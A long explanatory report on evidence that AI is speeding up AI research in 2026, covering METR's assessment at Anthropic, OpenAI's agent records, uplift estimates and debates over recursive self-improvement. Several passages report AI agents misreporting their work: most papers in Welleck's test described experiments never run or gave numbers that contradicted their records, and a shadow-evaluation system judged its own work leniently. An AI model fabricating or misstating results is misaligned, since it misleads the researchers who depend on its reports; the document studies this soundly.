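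A rise from 4% to 25% in four months could mean that more mathematicians used AI, that more of them disclosed it, or both. Customs around disclosure were unsettled. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new submission in two areas of mathematics during one week in September to look for statements about AI use. De Bie also planned to write to authors about their responsibility to report their methods properly. Letters like these can raise the measured share even if mathematicians don't change how they work.

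The 6% is also much too small to explain the doubling in combinatorics papers, unless AI use was far more common there than in mathematics generally or many authors did not report it. AI could also raise the number of papers without contributing any ideas, by making them faster to write.

Rule changes now also affect the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received about 42,000 papers across all subjects in October, despite a new limit on submissions per author. Growth under a stricter rule suggests strong demand to submit, but counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

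### Optimization problems

Optimization is probably closer to AI research than theorem proving, because much of the work of improving AI is making a program train or run more efficiently. METR followed seven optimization problems and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Two of the seven were contests in training small AI models quickly, where AI has set some of the records.

Mixed-integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Gurobi, a company that sells software for this, tests each annual release on the same machine and the same problems. From 2022 to 2025 its releases became faster by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, making the software about 1.4 times as fast overall. Gurobi does not credit AI in any of the announcements. MIPLIB, a public library of such problems, accepts improved solutions from anyone.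 The largest waves of improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020.

The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 675 points since 2013 on Elo, the scale used to rate chess players. That is around 50 a year, and the rate shows no sign of increasing. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change to the main version, a July 2026 patch that made the program 0.6% faster.

Progress on multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers, has been slower still. For matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the number of steps grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$. The best proven upper limit on $\omega$ fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010, all proved by people, lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.371339. AI has found better methods for matrices of particular sizes, but these don't lower the limit on $\omega$.

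METR found it puzzling that the rate of discovery had stayed flat. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported improving the best known results on five optimization problems, "every problem we attempted", using a simple model and very little money. METR would have expected such a cheap method to speed up the whole field.

METR's series end in August, so they don't show whether AI has sped up progress on these seven problems since then. AI has advanced the theory of algorithms, but some of those advances would make almost no difference in a practical test. OpenAI's October release included a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of length $n$, the standard method takes time proportional to $n \log n$. The new one lowers the exponent on $\log n$ from 1 to 0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect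 anyone to deploy it soon, but thinks the ideas behind such results could have practical value once people understand them.

November's strongly polynomial algorithm could matter more to Gurobi, because mixed-integer software typically solves many linear programs for each problem. But the proof only bounds the algorithm's worst-case performance, so the algorithm may not beat existing methods on ordinary problems. Gurobi's next annual release will be more informative, since the four releases METR compared all came out before AI had much chance to contribute.

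### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR offers four possible explanations: people spend more on AI in some fields, some problems suit language models better, some discoveries stay secret, and some fields keep better records.

Spending probably explains part of the surge in software flaws found. In April Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them, and fear of AI attacks has also encouraged spending on older methods of finding flaws. In mathematics, most solutions have been cheap. Binder estimates, with great uncertainty, that finding a solution cost an average of about $110 in computing across nine problems with usable data, while translating one into Lean cost about $940 across 49 problems. Navier–Stokes was an exception at about $2.7 million. These figures exclude failed attempts, so the total effort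 could still be large.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for missing discoveries on the problems described above, though it is a plausible one for missing discoveries about AI itself. A faster Gurobi would attract customers, Stockfish is open-source, and a lower exponent for matrix multiplication would bring its discoverers fame. Bad records can't be the main reason either, because Stockfish's testers measure its progress very precisely.

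The most likely of METR's explanations for the flat series is therefore that some fields' problems suit AI better than others. The difference could come from how much AI companies have trained their models on each field or from the problems themselves. For example, thirteen years of testing small changes may have used up most of Stockfish's easy improvements.

Part of the contrast may also come from what each series counts. A tally of 300 open problems rises whenever AI solves any of them, so people can choose the problems that models handle best, whereas the exponent for matrix multiplication improves only with progress on that one question. MIPLIB is evidence against this explanation, however, because it also offers many problems to choose from and still showed no acceleration. A company trying to build better AI is between these two cases, because it can choose among many possible improvements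 but can't skip the hard ones that hold up everything else.

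## Direct measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

AI companies can see from their own records whether AI is speeding up their research, and in 2026 some of those records became public. Deciding what to count is hard. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Some measure whether AI could do research, such as tests on research tasks and controlled trials that compare AI with people. Others measure how much it does in practice, such as staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Others come from company accounts, such as the number of researchers, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. Several metrics concern oversight, including how often AI systems subvert it.

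Any of these metrics can change for reasons other than AI automating research. A company might employ fewer researchers because it is short of money, and capital's share of spending might rise because chips cost more. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, for example, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

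### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The broadest measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

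METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

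When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The best direct measurement of AI research depends on benchmarks, and METR notes that models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks Anthropic uses.

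The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this interpretation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, Anthropic would then be progressing at about

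$$1 + 0.2 \times (2-1) = 1.2$$

times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic was therefore well short of automated AI research in the strict sense, even if AI had nearly doubled its pace.

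Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR took no payment, but one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

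Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust its judgment. He also says that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have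 told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

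The low figure for inference code is surprising, given that agents adapted software to graphics processors for September's factoring records. This may be because a factoring program has a single, easily checked goal, whereas inference code has to be fast, reliable and compatible with the systems around it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development".

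OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company had been measuring success. An AI system read the records of researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If those tasks failed more often than the others, leaving them out inflates the success rate.

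Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay steady despite the improvement. Or they may learn which tasks the agents do well and delegate more of those, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. First Proof avoids this problem by giving every system the same questions, but its questions are much less like a researcher's daily work.

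Longer tasks still needed supervision. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, so people still did most of the work of choosing ideas.

Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher's daily use cost more than $600 at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the November report. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full day to the running time.

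Falling attendance at office hours may be better evidence that AI is useful to researchers. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, apparently because researchers found that agents could answer most of their questions, and one team eventually stopped holding the sessions. The office hours weren't set up to measure AI, so there was little reason to manipulate the attendance figures.

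### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), Thomas Kwa of METR tries to use this figure to estimate uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of human researchers.

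Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $C$ and the amount of everything else, $N$:

$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose that it was half, that code output rises eightfold, and that AI does nothing for the rest of the work. The uplift is then

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83.$$

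This formula makes an assumption about how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa varied that assumption, and the answer barely changed. If AI makes coding 23 times as fast and researchers spend only 17% of their time on it because other work has become the bottleneck, the uplift is 2.75. If AI makes coding 4.8 times as fast and researchers spend 83% of their time on it because code is so valuable, the uplift is 2.91. Both cases produce about eight times as much code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

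The result is more sensitive to $\beta$. Kwa sets it to one half for simplicity but says a fuller analysis should vary it. Since $8^{1/3} = 2$, the simple formula gives an uplift above two only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding.

The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But wordiness probably can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026.

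A harder problem is code that works but isn't worth much. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham calls the tasks that produce it "Cadillac tasks", meaning things people would not have bothered to do before AI made them easy. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong described something similar in product development, where easier coding let a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

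Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. According to a note at the top of the post, others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did. The disagreement is understandable, because the argument assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, when they may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

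#### From researchers' speed to the pace of progress

A research uplift of 2.5 would not make models improve 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which progress depends on labor raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up progress by only

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77,$$

and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This would explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling while its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

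Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubled pace in METR's assessment to estimate the uplift behind it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Growth in training compute did not accelerate, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up, and researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must have grown by a factor of four to nine, the square of that increase. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find.

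The two approaches' estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace therefore differ by nearly a factor of three. Converting one measure into another is likely to introduce an error of about that size.

### A trial that people no longer want to join

A randomized trial avoids these models by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers list tasks they plan to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

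| Trial | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither newer result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

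Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on seven of them and nine hours on each of the other three, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it will find no benefit.

METR found other problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others struggled to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR believes that developers had become faster than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it in a trial, so this method will become less reliable as the effect it is meant to detect grows.

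#### Asking the researchers

Surveys are easier to run, and their results have risen quickly. Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median uplift of 2 in November 2025, according to a thread that wunan quotes on LessWrong. Kwa cites a median of 4 from a staff survey in March 2026, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about 12 in November. The groups and questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

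People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about that much. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and gave little weight to the report's staff survey, partly for this reason and partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

METR still runs its own surveys, and the one it published in May (METR, 2026) has separate questions about speed and the value of what people produce. The distinction matters because a person who does a Cadillac task 20 times as fast gains much less than 20 times the value.

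### Speed contests for training small models

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can rerun the measurements described so far. Two public contests in AI research come closer to adversarial checking, because entrants publish their code and rivals can test a claimed record. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time. In the CIFAR-10 contest, they do the same with a program that recognizes small images.

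These are the two training contests in METR's August survey. The survey found no clear acceleration in either, although AI had set some of the records, including Hiverge's. In April 2026 METR had also classified people's and agents' contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, according to *Notes*, its list of short research updates. Counting records would be a poor measure of contribution, because ten records that each save a fraction of a second could be worth less than one new method.

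The contests can also miss progress elsewhere. A trick that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one, and companies may keep their best training methods secret. The lack of acceleration by August is decent evidence that public AI agents had not transformed this kind of work. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, where METR reviewed data that included unreleased models and found faster progress in the same months.

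### When each measure first moved

For a comparison with results in other fields, each measure needs two dates: when the change happened and when outsiders could learn of it.

| Measure | First clear movement | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift that Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported | By November 2025, but unreliable | November 2025 |
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | Last quarter of 2025 (2.5 times the old level) | By early July 2026 |
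| Anthropic's benchmark index | After October 2025, with AI the main cause only later | METR's estimate, 5 November 2026 |
| Running time of OpenAI's agents compared with staff time | June 2026 or soon after | 6 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks | Between March and October 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| METR's developer trial | None by February 2026 | February 2026 |
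| NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests | None by August 2026 | August 2026 |

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so AI probably became the main cause at some point between then and October 2026. This is the most important date but also the least precise. The unit distance result in May and the attack on HAWK in July fall within the same period.

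Outsiders learned of the unit distance result when OpenAI announced it on 20 May, more than five months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic. People at Anthropic could see a change much earlier, because their code output had already more than doubled by the end of 2025, just before GPT-5.2 solved Erdős problem 728.

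## Arguments over whether success in checked fields carries over to AI research

AI began solving open mathematical problems and speeding up AI research within about a year of each other. Both may depend on the same abilities, or they may have improved separately as AI companies spent more on each. The timing isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because this has happened only once. People on both sides therefore argue from what the two kinds of work have in common.

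### Patel's case that AI research will follow mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Some of the evidence comes from AI companies, such as Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The rest is an argument from mathematics:

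1. AI can now solve very hard problems that people have stated precisely.
2. Solving stated problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics.
3. AI research has objective measures of success that AI can work to improve.
4. Methods that improve those measures tend to make AI better in general.
5. So AI research will soon change as mathematics has.

Patel concedes that AI's success in mathematics has been lopsided. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel agrees, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. Persistence made up for much of what it lacked. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher of that name, Patel (2026)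 compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years.

Mathematicians care about settling a conjecture mainly because the attempt may lead to new concepts. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains better models, and can use one without knowing why it works. Patel concludes that working through a long list of plausible ideas could be enormously valuable to an AI company, even though it would disappoint mathematicians.

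Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its central component, attention, as useful. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent system that was good at combining known ideas might have done it. But Douglas knows which ideas turned out to matter. A system working in 2015 would have had to pick them out from many others that looked equally promising.

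#### The replies of 24 November

Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define a metric before AI can improve on it. A good metric turns a vague aim into something AI can't satisfy by cheating, and Wu considers defining such metrics most of the work of building very capable AI. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that some good metrics already exist. During pre-training, when a language model first learns from large amounts of text, developers measure how well it predicts text they held back. Other possible metrics include how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

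Patel also argues that improvements on a narrow measure often turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it later worked well for generating images. They developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models later became useful in many other areas. But these are famous successes, and we can't tell from them how many methods improved one score and helped with nothing else.

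The reply shows that people can measure AI research objectively, but measurement in mathematics also takes less computing. Lean can reject a bad proof with little computing, while a company may have to train a large model to learn whether a new training method helps one. Tests on small models are cheaper but less reliable.

Wu's objection was also about data, which takes people a lot of work to produce. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better methods for filtering data and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. This is a reasonable answer for pre-training, but it is less convincing for later stages of training, where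 developers have to build tasks and scoring rules for work that is hard to judge.

A reader called Jim objected that people who use AI every day at work don't see anything like what Patel describes. Patel replied that current models are still worse than humans at almost everything, but that the argument requires only that they be good at AI research. If they are, they can help build successors that are good at other things too. AI's failures in ordinary jobs are therefore weaker evidence against the argument, and tests of AI research itself matter more.

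#### A test with a measurable goal

One such test is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The first comparison was with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. According to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the agents achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time for experiments.

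This result counts against Patel's argument because the goal was measurable. The agents could run experiments to see whether a technique helped, and they still fell far short of what people had found. But the result covers only one technique, and First Proof's scores suggest how much models can improve in a few months. If later models do much better on InnovationEval, that will confirm a prediction of Patel's argument that most benchmarks can't test.

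### Hilton's case that mathematics could come years earlier

Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, starts from the same property of mathematics and expects it to set mathematics apart:

1. Where a computer can check success cheaply, as in board games, developers have needed relatively little research to build superhuman AI.
2. Mathematics allows this kind of checking, because a formal proof is either valid or invalid.
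3. Most office work doesn't, so AI improves at it more slowly.
4. So AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while remaining worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

Hilton uses "vastly superhuman" to mean roughly that AI could solve any problem within a couple of hours that a human mathematician could have solved in ten years. Hilton thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years. Developers would need a way to generate suitable practice problems automatically and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs.

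For office work, AI companies may have to collect feedback that is slow and expensive to get. It might take months, for instance, to tell whether an AI ran a small business well. Hilton thinks building the infrastructure to collect such feedback could add a lag of two to five years or more.

The mathematical half of this forecast has held up well, and progress toward it has been fast. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far automatic translation has come. AI hasn't clearly met Hilton's full standard of solving such problems quickly and dependably. Navier–Stokes took days, and OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried for the October release, though some may be beyond any human mathematician too.

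However, Hilton's argument is easy to misapply to AI research. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and said AI research was possibly "a different story". So the argument supports a gap between mathematics and the general economy, but doesn't directly support one between mathematics and AI research.

#### What AI could do with everything that is cheap to check

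One reply to Hilton's post focuses on that omission. The commenter argues that if AI became superhuman at everything that is easy and cheap to check, it could probably do much of the programming at an AI company and some small-scale experiments. The commenter expects this to speed up AI research substantially, and suggests that fully automating research engineering might roughly triple the pace of AI progress.

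A very simple calculation shows how much that figure requires. Suppose that researchers alternate between engineering and other work, and that AI makes the engineering instantaneous. If engineering used to take a share $s$ of their time, they now work faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Eliminating engineering time would make research three times as fast if engineering had taken two thirds of the total time, but only 1.5 times as fast if it had taken one third. These estimates are rough because researchers would change what they do if engineering took no time. Still, they show why the speed of human work could limit research even with superhuman programming.

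The commenter also agreed more strongly with a modified version of Hilton's conclusion, that for several years AI might be superhuman in formal fields but still unable to fully automate AI research. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears, since both sides allow for a period in which AI speeds up AI research a lot but can't fully automate it.

Another exchange in the thread was about how models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter strongly suspected that they had become better at judging ordinary written proofs without translating them into a formal language. If so, the same skill might help them judge other work that is fairly easy to check, such as software. Hilton agreed that formal translation probably wasn't responsible, but guessed that problems with known answers still mattered, and no such answers exist for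 research that goes beyond what people can do.

The First Proof results from June support Hilton's caution. Several systems wrote out the routine steps and skipped the hardest one, a gap that a model able to judge proofs reliably should have noticed. October's better scores suggest that this weakness is shrinking, at least in mathematics.

### Hard to fake, but possibly unrepresentative

If Hilton is right about training, hard-to-fake results are a biased early sign of automated AI research. A strict check that is easy to run lets outsiders trust a result, but it also lets developers train a model on thousands of similar tasks. The most trustworthy results therefore tend to come from fields where models are furthest ahead of their general ability. Raising the standard of proof doesn't remove this bias, and could make it worse by excluding the messier work that most resembles research.

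Some of the better evidence for this comes from comparing two tests of Claude Opus 4.8. The model settled 30% of the open conjectures in Adamczewski's benchmark. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and colleagues tested it in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an AI system investigate each one and write its own paper, and asked the original authors to grade the results.

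Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature report from August, reports that one question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

The system was good at engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and it caught some of its own fabrications. Its research judgment was much worse. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped. Some experts told Nature that the system lacked guardrails and that better software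 around the model would fix part of the problem.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The shadow evaluation is good evidence of a chasm, but as a single measurement it can't show that the chasm is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such evaluations regularly with better models and software.

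Tests in other sciences also point to a gap. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to existing scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions from their own work and listed conditions that an acceptable follow-up must meet. None of the 135 papers met every condition, which is a demanding standard, but 114 also failed a more basic integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

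Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a result that at first seems to conflict with Welleck's. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, 936 agents produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. In blinded comparisons with recent human preprints, raters scored the agents' work higher for rigor but lower for novelty and significance. One possible explanation is that a false claim can look rigorous until someone compares it with the records, as in Welleck's check. The tasks also differed, so the agents may have been more careful in the larger study.

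A proof or an attack on a cipher is best treated as an early sign that AI can do the checkable parts of AI research. It is weaker evidence of when AI will manage the whole process, because that also depends on how far the less checkable skills lag behind, which such results can't show.

### The apple-picking model

Patel and Hilton both treat a kind of work as something AI either can or can't do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR ask what happens when AI can do only part of it. They compare possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents can reach only the low ones but pick them faster.

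Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples within the agents' reach. A company spends $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, who find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}.$$

The left-hand term is the low apples, which both people and agents pick. The other is the high apples, which only people can reach.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tree has 100 apples, and agents can reach 60 of them. Spending is in millions of dollars, with $r_H = 0.1$ and $r_A = 0.5$. At first, agents are the better investment. As they use up the low apples, each extra dollar buys less, and the company should switch to people once the two returns are equal. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

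$$\frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A-r_H)}{(1-\lambda)r_H} = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.4\times0.1} = 2\ln 6 \approx 3.6.$$

By then the agents have picked 50 apples. The table compares three ways to spend the next $3.6 million.

| Spending | Apples picked | Apples left |
|---|---|---|
| First $3.6 million, on agents | 50 | 50 |
| Next $3.6 million, on the same agents | 8 | 42 |
| Next $3.6 million, on people instead | 15 | 35 |
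| Next $3.6 million, on new agents that can also reach half of the high apples | 25 | 25 |

The same agents picked 50 apples with the first $3.6 million but would pick only eight with the next $3.6 million. A new generation of agents produces another jump, which runs out in the same way. Between jumps, people keep picking the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Agents leave the company further ahead but don't permanently raise the rate of progress, whereas in standard models of AI-assisted research they do.

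The model also implies that two runs of an agent can be worth much less than two people. Cunningham and Shetty estimate how much agents could add to a well-studied algorithm in March 2026 before progress stalled. They put it at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another, so the estimate is very rough.

#### When progress would sustain itself

In AI research, solving some problems makes the next generation of agents more capable. Progress then depends on how many new problems agents can solve with each gain in capability, and how much more capable those solutions make them. Cunningham and Shetty express this in terms of time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete. If doubling the horizon leads to improvements that more than double it again, progress accelerates without human help.

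Suppose instead that each doubling leads to only 0.8 of another. The gains then shrink with every generation, and the total is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

doublings, or a horizon 32 times as long. That would still be a large increase, but it would end. If each doubling led to 1.2 more, the gains would grow without limit until something else stopped them. These numbers are also only illustrations. Nobody has measured the real figure, and a small error in it could decide between the two outcomes.

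#### How well the model fits

In an early 2026 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent spent about two days trying some 700 changes to a program that trains a small language model. About 20 of them helped, and together they shortened training by roughly 11%. Most were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy described the work as real but not yet ground-breaking research.

The NanoGPT speedrun looks similar. Over 77 records, entrants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Cunningham and Shetty found that four recent records were set with AI help, and they describe two AI patches that saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a method that people devised for adjusting a model during training, saved 21%. But the comparison slightly favors the human work, because Muon arrived in October 2024, when a run still took more than half an hour and there was more time left to save.

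The mathematical results since May are harder to interpret. Cunningham and Shetty define a "low" apple as one that agents can reach, so no success on a hard problem can contradict their model, even though few mathematicians would have called the Riemann hypothesis low. The model predicts that a given generation of agents will run out of things it can do. Testing this would require continuing to run one unchanged system on the same set of problems. Adamczewski's results come close to such a test, and they show strongly diminishing returns to spending, but not the hard ceiling that the simplest version of the model predicts.

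The model also assumes that one discovery never brings another within reach. The attack on HAWK is a counterexample, because Claude built on a theorem that people had proved the year before. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can enable AI discoveries, and expect this to smooth out the jumps. AI discoveries could also speed up human progress if people build on them, as they did after the unit distance result.

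### Experiments, computing power and the choice of problem

A failed proof attempt wastes only tokens. One commenter on Hilton's post considered this freedom to retry especially important, because few real-world tasks allow it. This freedom also makes mathematics easy to split among thousands of agents. Ten thousand agents doing AI research, by contrast, would soon compete for processors, which they would need for experiments as well as to run the agents themselves.

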